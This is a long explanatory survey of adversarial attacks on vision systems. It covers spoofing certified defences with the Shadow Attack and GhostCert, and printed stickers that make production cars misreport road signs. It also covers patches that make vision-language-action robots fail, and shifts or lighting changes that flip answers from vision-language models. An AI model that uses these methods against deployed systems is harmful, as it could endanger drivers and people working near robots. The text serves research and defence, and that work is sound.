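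An ordinary attack often stops just across the boundary between two labels. Noisy copies of the altered image then receive a mixture of labels, so the smoothed classifier returns a small radius or abstains. Ghiasi and colleagues instead searched for a change that would give a large batch of noisy copies the same wrong label. This takes a larger L2 change, so they set no L2 limit. Their method, the Shadow Attack, controls the appearance of the change by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in the average level of a colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting changes are smooth and nearly colour-neutral. The attack edits pixel values directly and involves no physical shadow.

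The less restricted version of the attack found an adversarial example for every test image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version limited to purely grey changes succeeded on 98.5%. Ghiasi and colleagues compared the mean certified radius of the attacked images with that of natural ones:

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
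| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper claims that attacked images receive larger radii on average across the models and noise levels, but its results support this only for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the mean radii of attacked and unattacked images are practically equal at σ = 0.25, and the attacked images have clearly smaller radii at 0.5 and 1.0. The method tries different wrong labels and keeps the best result, but the search was less thorough on ImageNet, where the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels to save computing time. Trying more could only have raised the attacked images' radii, though these results don't show by how much.

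Attacked images aren't easy to filter out by radius, even though their average radius is smaller. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the radii had a standard deviation of 0.22 for natural images and 0.19 for attacked ones. If both sets of radii roughly follow a bell curve, requiring a radius of at least 0.5 would accept about a quarter of the attacked images and reject nearly a third of the natural ones.

The problem affects deterministic methods as well as smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer of a network and certifies an L∞ limit. With a limit of 8 grey levels per pixel value, nine small networks gave correct, certified labels to an average of 28% of natural CIFAR-10 images and wrong, certified labels to 33% of attacked images. The attack had to target the certificate to do this well, since adversarial examples built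 only to change the label received weaker certificates. The same approach could in principle work against Lipschitz networks. Their certified radius depends on the margin, so an attacker can search for an image that gives a wrong label a large margin.

### Spoofing with smaller changes

The Shadow Attack left open whether spoofing needs such large changes. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) limits the total L2 change to between 2 and 10. Its attack, GhostCert, alters only the regions of an image that most influence the classifier, and follows the outlines of objects so the edits look natural. The attacker knows the network's parameters and the noise level.

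Vo and colleagues tested three defences that use randomized smoothing: a single network, an ensemble of three networks, and the diffusion-based DensePure. They used 100 correctly classified ImageNet pictures for each defence and noise level.

One of these pictures had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed it by an L2 distance of 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label. GhostCert changed it by only 4 and obtained 1.23. Smoothing used 1,000 noisy copies, according to an appendix to *Certified but Fooled!* (2025), and with that many copies the largest radius it can report for any label at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If σ was 0.5, all 1,000 copies of GhostCert's picture received the same wrong label.

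On a 224-by-224 image, an L2 distance of 4 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.6 grey levels, and is roughly a fifth of the distance produced by shifting the image one pixel sideways. A spoofing attack has to move the image outside the certified ball, but current balls are so small that it can do this and still change the image far less, in L2 distance, than ordinary camera movement does.

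In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the defence certifies that label. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. More noise made targeted spoofing much harder. In a smaller trial with 20 images at σ = 0.5, GhostCert succeeded on none of the images with a change of 2 and on 30% with a change of 10.

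Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, appear more successful. GhostCert's success rate was almost 100% against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, and between 30% and 100% against DensePure, depending on the size of the change. But in the appendix, an attack counts as a success whenever the defence does not certify the image with its original label. This may include images on which the defence abstained, so these percentages are upper limits on the rate of spoofed certificates.

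Against the single network, the spoofed radii usually matched or exceeded those of the original pictures, but against the ensemble at σ = 1.0, every attack produced smaller radii than the originals. Vo and colleagues regard DensePure as the most effective of the three defences.

People also compared pairs of altered pictures, one from each attack, and chose the one that looked more natural. They chose the GhostCert picture 74% of the time at an L2 distance of 2 and 62% of the time at a distance of 10. The comparison ranks the two attacks, but it doesn't measure how often people would notice that a picture had been altered.

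### Does a certificate separate clean images from attacked ones?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen et al., 2025) argues that it can. A certified radius is a safe estimate of the distance to the nearest image with a different label. If the image is clean, that neighbour may be an adversarial example. If the image is already adversarial, the neighbour may be a clean image or another adversarial example with a third label. The program reports a radius in each case, and the radius can't be used to tell which case applies. The paper's Theorem 1 states formally that certificates exist for both clean and attacked inputs, so having one does not show that an input is clean.

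The simplest example is a classifier with a constant output. If its expected score for one label, pA, is 0.75 for every image, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.67σ, or 0.34 at σ = 0.5. Every image receives this same certificate, including attacked images and pure noise, even though the classifier's output does not depend on the image.

Labelled test data would reveal this classifier's failure. On ImageNet it would be right for one label in 1,000, so its certified accuracy would be 0.1%. The example therefore doesn't undermine certified accuracy as a measurement on test images, but it is a reason not to treat a certificate as a sign of trustworthiness at inference time, when there are no labels to compare with.

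Cullen and colleagues also reject the weaker idea that a radius measures how much effort an attack would take, because an attacker can use the certificates as a guide, as *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed.

Radii do carry some statistical information, since the Shadow Attack's ImageNet images had smaller radii than natural ones at σ = 0.5. But at the same noise level, GhostCert produced radii close to or above those of the original images for both the single network and the ensemble. A filter tuned to the Shadow Attack would therefore have offered little protection against GhostCert.

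### What the theorem still guarantees

Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both accept that the certificates they spoofed are mathematically valid, and their results are what the theorem predicts. Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so an attack that moves an image from the center of one to the center of another must change it by at least the sum of their radii. In the GhostCert example, the radii were 0.40 and 1.23, and the attack changed the image by 4, more than the minimum of 1.63.

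An attacker limited to changes of size R therefore cannot turn a correct label into a wrong one that carries a certificate of radius R. Cullen and colleagues concede this for attackers known to be limited to such changes. The disagreement is about whether anything in a given system enforces that limit. Nothing does when the attacker can put a sticker on the sign. There is also a wider dispute about whether L2 certificates are worth having despite this.

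A confined attacker can still make the system abstain. Under smoothing, changing an image by a distance d can reduce its certified radius by up to d. If a system requires a radius of 0.5 at inference time and an attacker can change images by 0.5, a clean image must have a radius of 1.0 to be guaranteed to pass the check after an attack. Ignoring sampling error, DensePure's guarantee of a correct answer that also passes the check therefore drops from 77.8% of ImageNet images to 67.0%, and an attacker may be able to force abstentions on the 10.8% that lose the guarantee.

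Larger changes can cause far more abstentions. When Vo and colleagues ran targeted attacks with an L2 change of 2 on the single network at σ = 0.5, it abstained on 84% of images, all of which it had labelled correctly before the attack. Mangal and colleagues point out that a failed check proves nothing about the image and that attackers can exploit such failures to make a system less useful. If the system refers uncertified images to a person, such an attack would send that person most of the images.

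## What have stickers and patches done to real vision systems?

The spoofing attacks by Ghiasi, Vo and their colleagues edited pixel values directly. An attacker on a street or in a workshop rarely has that access and instead has to put something in front of the camera, such as a printed patch in the scene or a sticker on a road sign or the lens. Researchers have misled image classifiers with such patterns since 2017 and later tested them on traffic-sign systems in production cars and on robot arms. Success varies widely with the system attacked, the viewing conditions and how success is defined.

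### Why a printed pattern can work from many positions

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 studies, describes how a pattern designed on a computer loses detail before it reaches a network. A printer reproduces fine detail and colour imperfectly, and a camera then photographs the print under changing light, weather, distance and angle. Changes of a few grey levels per pixel are often lost, so most physical attacks use a bold texture in one part of the picture instead of faint noise across all of it.

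In the patch threat model, the attacker picks a region that covers at most a stated share of the picture. The attacker can set pixels inside the region to any value from 0 to 1 but cannot change pixels outside it. An L2 limit instead restricts the total change to the picture, and even a small patch usually exceeds every radius certified so far.

A small region can decide the label because a network combines evidence from all parts of a picture, and ordinary training does not stop one part from supplying most of it. To make a pattern that works from many positions, the attacker searches for the one with the highest average success over many scenes, positions, rotations and levels of brightness. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixels does badly on that average, so the search tends to find features that still work when the view changes. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025)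 likewise seeks a single patch that stays effective as a robot moves and the scene changes.

A high average doesn't guarantee the same result from every view, and printed patches weaken as conditions get harder. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at distances of up to 9 metres. They tested the patches on object detectors, which locate and label each object in a picture. The score for finding people, which reflects both misses and false alarms, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew. Brighter light also weakened the patches.

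The choice of detector mattered at least as much. Zheng and colleagues tested patches meant to hide people on digital pictures with no defence in place. The patches cut the same score to 5% for one detector but only to 65% for another, even though the team had computed them with full access to the detectors tested. An attack's success rate against one network is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against another.

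### The first patches and sign stickers

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. It was a small piece of paper that made a classifier label a picture "toaster" when it was placed next to an object in the picture. A classifier has to return one label for the whole picture, so a patch can change that label without covering the object.

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier label it a speed limit sign. In tests from this early work, reported in SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report*, a printed overlay that looked like an ordinary stop sign was classified as "Speed Limit 45" every time. An altered right-turn sign was classified as a stop sign in two-thirds of tests, and smaller stickers on a stop sign caused a misclassification in every test.

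The headline was broader than the experiment, which fooled a sign classifier, a model that receives a picture of a sign and only has to name it. A car must first find the sign in a wide, moving view. Lu and colleagues soon reported that the same altered stop signs did not fool the leading object detectors of the time. Their result shows that an attack with a perfect success rate against a classifier can fail when the task changes. It does not show that detectors are safe, since later attacks were designed for them.

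Much of the later work on signs also includes no road tests. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patterns along the edges of signs printed on A4 paper. All four classifiers classified the unaltered prints correctly, so the patterns, not poor photographs, caused the errors on the altered ones. The attack succeeded less often on paper than on digital images. Some of the photographs were taken straight on from half a metre, where a print 20 cm wide fills as much of the frame as a 60 cm road sign does from a metre and a half. A car has to recognise a sign from much farther away.

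### Stickers on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) altered the camera instead of the objects. They placed a mostly transparent sticker with a few small coloured dots over the lens. Dots so close to the lens are far out of focus, so they appear in the picture as soft, translucent blots. The attacker cannot produce fine texture this way and so has much less freedom than with a printed patch, but the same blots appear in every frame, whatever the camera points at.

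The sticker was meant to make the classifier give one chosen wrong label to all objects of one kind, such as "computer mouse" for every keyboard. Li and colleagues filmed real objects through printed stickers for five such pairs of labels. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label about half the time and the right label 27% of the time. In a digital simulation on ImageNet pictures of street signs, accuracy fell from 64% to 18%, and the classifier gave the chosen label 33% of the time on average over 50 randomly selected targets. The real stickers may have succeeded more often partly because of the pairs chosen, since a keyboard and a mouse often appear in the same photographs.

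The blots are hard to notice but change the picture a lot in L2 distance. A blot with a radius of 40 pixels and at most 30% opacity, as in one of the paper's illustrations, changes a picture by an L2 distance of about 13 if the blot's colour differs from the scene by 0.5.

The attacker needs physical access to the camera and full knowledge of the network. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) classes both the lens sticker and the stop-sign method as white-box attacks, which use the network's internal parameters. These conditions suit a worst-case test but are harder to meet against a commercial product whose maker keeps the network secret.

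### Traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale

The first large measurement of attacks on traffic-sign systems in cars that people can buy appeared in 2025 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. Ningfei Wang led the work as a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, and the team tested attacks that other academics had published. UC Irvine (2025) describes the stickers as swirling, multicoloured designs and quotes Wang as saying that anyone with common software, a graphics card and a colour printer could make them.

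Some of these attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but they did not work reliably on others. The overall success rate was much lower than the team expected from earlier papers. Part of the reason may be that the attacker cannot inspect a commercial network and has to design the sticker on a different one. The team also identified another major factor outside the network.

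Many commercial systems keep a sign, such as a speed limit, in memory for its location once they have recognised it, even if later frames do not show it clearly. The team calls this spatial memorisation. It makes a hiding attack, which aims to stop the car from noticing a real sign, considerably harder. The sticker has to work for the whole time the sign is in view, because one lapse can be enough for the system to store the sign.

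Most earlier papers counted the share of pictures or frames in which an attack worked. The NDSS team designed new measures of success that model the memory mathematically and count success for the system as a whole. A simplified case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a car captures *n* usable frames of a sign, that a sticker hides the sign in each frame with probability *h*, and that a single correct reading puts the sign in memory. If the frames are independent, then

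chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach = *h*ⁿ

An attack reported as 90% successful per frame (*h* = 0.9) would fool all 20 frames on only 12% of drives, so the car would register the sign on the other 88%. Even at 99% per frame, the car would register the sign on 18% of drives.

Memory has the opposite effect on an appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that isn't there. If a pattern produces a false reading in each frame with probability *a*, and one false reading is enough, then

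chance of a false sign = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

With *a* = 0.1 and 20 frames, this comes to 88%, so a pattern that fails in nine frames out of ten would still make the display show a false sign on most drives.

Real frames are correlated because consecutive ones look nearly the same, so a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 frames gave the same result, the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of drives and the appearing attack on 10%. Actual systems will fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a system that waits for several matching readings before it stores a sign will resist false signs better. The hiding attack is also limited because printed patterns tend to be weakest when the car is still far away. When the NDSS team reassessed existing attacks with its own measures, some results contradicted claims in earlier papers.

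*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) later tested an appearing attack on two commercial systems from leading car brands. The researchers drove each car past the pattern ten times per scenario, with the pattern either ahead of the car or off to one side. In 97% of runs the car displayed a sign that did not exist, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over and be counted again on the next run.

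The two results are compatible because some attacks, especially those that benefit from memory, can work nearly every time even if the overall success rate across many published attacks is low. However, the second test covered only two systems, in a small number of drives on a sunny afternoon.

It also measured what appeared on the dashboard or central screen. A false speed limit on a screen may only confuse the driver, but it could slow the car if the cruise control acts on it. The outcome depends on what other information the car uses, such as a map or input from the driver. These experiments show that printed patterns can make some production cars misreport signs. They do not estimate how often a misreported sign would lead to an accident, or how often anyone would try to cause one.

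### Patches against robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bottle into the pot". The model receives new images after each movement or short series of movements, so a patch left in view can affect hundreds of decisions in a row. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

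The clearest figures from a physical robot come from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They placed a printed patch, 18 cm square and facing the overhead camera, in the workspace of an arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model. The robot attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

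The attacker in this study has "grey-box" access, meaning they can query the model and use some internal information but cannot alter it or command the robot. They must also settle on the pattern after seeing only the start of the robot's movement. In simulation, the attack with 30 frames made the robot fail 81% of the time on average. With ten frames, it was much weaker on some tasks, and the robot failed only a third of the time on the group of tasks testing spatial arrangements.

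Failure rates of this kind include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Han, Yao and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the LIBERO tasks without any patch. An ordinary patch can also cause failures, by covering something useful or looking unfamiliar. A fair test therefore needs a control with an ordinary patch of the same size. The physical trial by Wang and colleagues compared the adversarial patch only with no patch, so it can't separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of a new object on the table.

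Three simulated studies did include such a control:

| Study and model under attack | Attacker's access | Success with no patch (%) | With an ordinary patch (%) | With an adversarial patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: OpenVLA | Queries only | 76.5 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| Liu and colleagues: π0 | None; pattern designed on another model | 93.0 | 76.3 | 24.3 |
| Liu and colleagues: OpenVLA-OFT | None; pattern designed on another model | 96.3 | 87.5 | 49.3 |
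| Wu and colleagues: OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks | Inserts the pattern into camera images | 91.0 | 80.0 | 9.0 |
| Wu and colleagues: OpenVLA, long tasks | Inserts the pattern into camera images | 54.2 | 24.2 | 0.8 |

In the last row, a patch of random colours accounts for 30 points of the 53-point fall. The adversarial content has a large effect of its own in every row, but comparing results only with and without the adversarial patch would overstate that effect, by more than a factor of two in the last row.

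Han and colleagues designed patches that look like natural pictures instead of coloured noise, so that people would be less likely to notice them. Their query-only attacker sees the robot's planned actions but nothing inside the model. At its full setting, the attack made about 200,000 queries for each patch, which would be hard to do unnoticed on someone else's robot but easy on a copy of the same model. The paper labels one set of results "physical" because the patches came from a model trained on real-world data, but the robot was still simulated. It failed 79.3% of the time in that setting. When the attacker had full access to the model, patches covering 1% or less of the image had modest effects, but covering 2% caused a 77% failure rate and covering 5% caused a 99% failure rate.

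In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present the attack that assumes the least access to its targets. They designed each patch with full access to one robot model, then used it unchanged against four others. In the simulator, they placed the patch, a 25 cm square, under an object that the robot had to handle. The average success rate of each of the four other models fell by at least 46 percentage points. Success fell much less on some tasks. On spatial tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 88% with a random patch.

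The patch's position mattered a great deal. When the same patch lay elsewhere on the table, π0 succeeded at least half the time, and the other models at least 73% of the time. An attacker can also use position to choose which object the robot mishandles. In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second one. Fewer than 4% of these runs succeeded, but in nearly nine in ten failed runs the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The researchers also printed both patches and report that they disrupted a real robot, though the main paper gives no success rates for that trial.

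Having several cameras gives a robot only limited protection against adversarial objects. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an object visible to only one camera lowered success by 14.3% to 18.6%. Objects in view of the wrist cameras did more harm than those in view of the overhead camera, probably because the robot relies on its wrist cameras for the details of a grasp.

All of these experiments used research robots or simulators, and most used models that anyone can download. They provide strong evidence that current VLA models are vulnerable to a well-placed pattern. They do not establish how often a factory robot would fail, since a proprietary model, force limits or a separate safety controller might prevent an error or contain it.

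### Effects that outlast the patch

Removing a patch restores a robot's camera image but does not correct the robot's position. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They ran a simulated robot with a patch in its camera images, removed the patch at a chosen moment, and checked whether the robot could still finish the task in the remaining time. They added the patch to the images digitally and did not test a printed one.

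The researchers used only runs that the robot completed when undisturbed. They removed the patch two seconds after it first had a clear effect on the robot's commands. On long tasks, the robot then succeeded in only 36.2% of runs. With a random patch, it recovered in 95.7% of runs.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the adversarial patch did more damage simply because it left the robot further off course. They disturbed the robot's commands by the same amount as the patch at each step, but in random directions, and the robot recovered in 89.9% of runs. When errors of the same size always pushed in one direction, it recovered in 87.0%. Neither the size of the errors nor their persistence in one direction explains the damage, and the study does not identify what does. A second group of tasks gave similar results, with recovery in 39.3% of runs after the adversarial patch and in 85.4% after the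 steady push.

No object left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ran out of time. The states were therefore bad to continue from, but not necessarily unrecoverable. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with a longer time limit.

The real arm in the trial by Han and colleagues instead froze when the researchers put a printed patch in view while it was placing a slice of bread in a basket. It resumed when they took the patch away and froze again when they put it back. An arm that stands still does not disturb the scene, so it has little to recover from. The lasting harm that Wu and colleagues found comes from movement in the wrong direction, which suggests that the effects of a patch that only stops a robot are easier to undo than those of one that misdirects it.

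A defence has little time to respond to a patch. Wu and colleagues trained an additional component to act correctly with the patch still in view, and tested it on runs that were still recoverable when it took over. Success on long tasks rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the component was switched on 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect, but was only 20.5% when it was switched on after two seconds. Training the model on pictures with adversarial patches worked about as well, and lost just as much effectiveness when delayed. A safeguard that recognises every patch can therefore still fail if it needs two seconds to respond, and full randomized smoothing takes far longer than that.

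## What do crops, shifts and changes of light do to a classifier?

Someone has to design an adversarial patch and put it in place. Crops, small camera movements and changes of light happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also choose among them. If a random shift changes the label one time in twenty, the label will change at about that rate as a camera drifts, but an attacker who can try many shifts on each picture and keep the most harmful one will succeed more often.

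### A one-pixel turn of the camera

When a camera turns slightly to the right, the scene moves left in the picture. One column of pixels drops out at the left edge, a new column enters at the right edge, and the rest move one place to the left. Nearly all the pixel values change, and the L2 distance between the two pictures is well beyond current certified radii, yet a person would struggle to tell them apart.

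Many studies instead use a circular shift, in which columns pushed off the left edge of the image reappear on the right. Cameras don't produce such shifts, but they are popular because they keep every pixel, which lets designers build networks whose predictions provably don't change when the image is shifted this way.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested realistic shifts on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels, took a 224 by 224 crop, and moved the crop by one pixel. They used only images in which the labelled object stayed fully in view in every crop, so a missing object can't explain the results.

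They recorded the predicted label and the representation, which is a list of several hundred to about two thousand numbers that a network computes before it chooses a label. Other software can use the representation for tasks such as image search. To judge whether a representation had changed meaningfully, they used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 images of the same class, and checked whether the shifted crop led to the same picture.

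For DINOv2, a large image model from Meta, the worst one-pixel shift changed this nearest neighbour for 37.6% of images and the label for 6.6%. For ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, the figures were 53.7% and 13.6%. Random one-pixel shifts changed DINOv2's nearest neighbour 15.2% of the time and its label 2.4%.

The nearest-neighbour test is strict. All the candidates belong to the same class, and several may be almost equally similar to the test image, so a small change in the representation can swap first and second place. The 37.6% figure matters for an image search built on DINOv2. For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, the relevant figure is 6.6%, which counts every change of label, even from a wrong label to the right one.

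Larger shifts change a classifier's label more often when an attacker chooses them than when they are random. At nine pixels, the worst shift changed DINOv2's label for 15.8% of images, while random shifts changed it 4.1% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 30.2% and 8.4%.

### Why one pixel can matter

A network shrinks a picture in stages, and the result can depend on the picture's exact position. If a row of values is 0, 1, 0, 1 and a layer keeps every second value, beginning with the first, it keeps 0 and 0. After a one-pixel shift, the row is 1, 0, 1, 0, and the layer keeps 1 and 1. Engineers call this error aliasing. After a two-pixel shift, the layer keeps 0 and 0 again. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found the same pattern in VGG networks, whose ImageNet accuracy peaked when the shift matched the step of the shrinking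 layers and dipped in between.

Vision transformers such as DINOv2 cut a picture into square tiles, often 16 pixels wide, and convert each tile into a list of numbers. A shift moves pixels across the borders between tiles, which slightly changes the contents of every tile.

In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measured how shifts affect XCiT-Small, a small transformer that classifies 82.0% of ImageNet images correctly. A random circular shift left 91.4% of its labels unchanged. They then let an attacker pick any whole-pixel circular shift of up to six pixels in each direction, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all 169 positions. Accuracy fell to 70.9%. In a redesigned version that filters out fine detail before each downsampling step, accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but training took seven times as long.

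An exact guarantee against circular shifts does not extend to other shifts. Michaeli and Soudry also tested a version of XCiT-Small that kept its label under every whole-pixel circular shift, and found that a random half-pixel shift still changed 6% of its labels. Shifman and Weiss found a similar limit in AFC, a convolutional network built to be invariant to circular shifts. The worst realistic one-pixel shift changed AFC's nearest neighbour for 10.2% of images and its label for 2.7%. AFC is still far steadier than DINOv2, but less accurate (74.9% against 84.1%). The proof of its invariance holds only if no pixels enter or leave the picture, and some do whenever a camera turns.

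### Shifts and vision-language models

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They asked the models simple questions about photographs, then shifted the photographs sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of four. The shifts were circular, so pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. In one example, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but no after the picture moved by two pixels.

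Across 560 images, at least one shift changed the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o for 19% of them and the answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for 17%. Any one shift changed the answer only 8% of the time for GPT-4o and 7% for Gemini. Cropping a few pixels from every edge or adding a thin black border had almost the same effect.

If each of the eight shifts independently had an 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, about half the images would be affected. Only 19% were, so the changes cluster on a minority of images. These tend to be the hard ones, since Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right about images on which their answers stayed the same.

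*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates for a newer open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on about 14,000 images. Larger models in the study gave more correct answers but were no less sensitive to such changes. The shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, a test that compared only average accuracy before and after the shift would have missed most of the instability.

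| Output tested | Change | Altered by one random change (%) | Altered by at least one permitted change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, label | Crop moved by one pixel | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| DINOv2, label | Crop moved by one pixel | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | Crop moved by one pixel | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o, answer | Circular shift of up to 16 pixels | 8 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer | Circular shift of up to 16 pixels | 7 | 17 |
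| Qwen3-VL-2B, answer | Circular shift | 6.2 | 16.8 |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and the sizes of the shifts differ. But in each row the right-hand figure is about two and a half times the figure beside it, so a test that uses only random shifts will understate what an attacker could do. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and several generations of models have been released since.

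### Between the camera and the certified array

An L2 certificate applies to the array that enters the classifier. By then, the camera has set the exposure and corrected the colours, and software has usually resized and cropped the picture. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks*, define a physical attack as one that alters the scene before the camera forms an image. Such a change passes through all of this processing, and some steps can spread a small local change over the whole array.

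Resizing doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as it always works the same way. Suppose software shrinks a square photograph from 4,096 pixels a side to 256 by averaging blocks of 16 by 16. Averaging divides the L2 size of any change by at least 16, so a certified radius of 1 on the small picture covers every change of up to 16 to the photograph. The larger radius gives no extra protection against shadows or changes of brightness, because they also measure 16 times as much on the photograph as on the small picture. Moving the photograph by one of its own pixels moves the small picture by only a sixteenth of a pixel, but the resulting L2 distance is about 1.4, which is outside the certified radius.

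This reasoning fails when the crop can move. Many systems first run a detector that draws a box around an object, then cut out the box and resize it for the classifier. If something elsewhere in the scene makes the detector place the box one pixel further left, nearly every value in the classifier's input array changes, even though the object looks the same. The certificate for the old crop does not cover the new one. Shifman and Weiss's remedy is to choose the crop with a fixed rule, without changing the classifier.

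Automatic camera settings can have the same effect. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) shone light onto objects in an office and noted that the camera changed its colour balance in response. A bright spot in one corner of a scene can therefore alter pixel values in the opposite corner.

*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) traced one source of error in vision-language models to preprocessing. When the researchers added blank space around pictures, without removing any of the content, accuracy fell by up to 10%. The loss came from the software that shrinks the enlarged picture before it reaches the model, which leaves fewer pixels for the original picture. Accuracy hardly changed for models that accept pictures at their original resolution. The models also did worse when the picture was in the top-left corner of the frame than when it was in the middle.

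### Brightness

In *TSS*, Li and colleagues report that an attacker with no knowledge of the network can cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% by randomly changing brightness by up to 40% in either direction. They define a brightness change as adding the same amount to every pixel value, so the strongest changes add or subtract 0.4. These changes make the picture very dark or washed-out, but a person could still usually recognise the subject.

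However, Li and colleagues present this as an attack, and an attacker may try several random settings on each picture and keep any that fools the classifier. The 21.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of accuracy after a single random change of lighting.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the average effects of a range of realistic edits, with no attacker choosing among them. Brightness changes lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier based on OpenAI's CLIP from 68.4% to 66.3%, and of one based on DINOv2 from 86.6% to 85.7%. On Food101, a collection of photographs of dishes, the two classifiers lost 3.6 and 3.3 percentage points. Blur did more damage, and defocusing the pictures lowered the CLIP classifier's ImageNet accuracy to 60.1%.

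Losses of 52.6 points in one study and 0.9 in another do not necessarily conflict, because the tests differ in the classifier, the range of brightness and how the setting was chosen. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributes. A classifier that is right at nearly every brightness can still fail at one setting within the range, which is enough for an attacker but barely changes the average. The averages are also net figures, so gains on some images may hide losses on others, as they did in Wani and colleagues' tests of shifts.

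Changes in lighting also affect newer models. *PARC* (2025) compared many ways of varying the images and questions given to vision-language models, and found lighting changes among the most damaging image variations.

There is much less evidence about natural lighting in actual accidents. Fang and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla Model S hit a white lorry trailer. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. This is a single case, and the account comes from the manufacturer. The driver also missed the trailer, so the crash is a poor example of a change that misleads a machine but not a person.

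### Shadows

Zhong and colleagues cast triangular shadows on traffic signs and searched for positions that would make a classifier misread the signs. The attacker needs only the classifier's confidence scores. A search program starts with a set of candidate triangles, measures how much each one lowers the correct label's score, moves their corners towards those of the best triangles found so far, and stops at the first triangle that changes the label.

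With simulated shadows of average darkness, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of test images of American signs and 90.5% of German ones. With faint shadows, which left 70% of the original lightness, it succeeded on 72.7% and 66.7%. A program searched for these shadows. Successful searches took an average of 91 attempts on the American signs and 127 on the German ones, so most of the triangular shadows it tried left the label unchanged. The chance that a passing shadow changes the label must be far lower than these success rates.

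In the outdoor test, the researchers shaded one 25 mph speed limit sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed it while moving towards it. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames and labelled it 35 mph in 96% of them, so a majority vote over the frames would not have corrected the error. Indoors, they lit four speed limit signs with a flashlight in a dark stairwell and filmed 100 frames of each. The classifier misread three of the signs in every frame and the fourth in 95% of frames.

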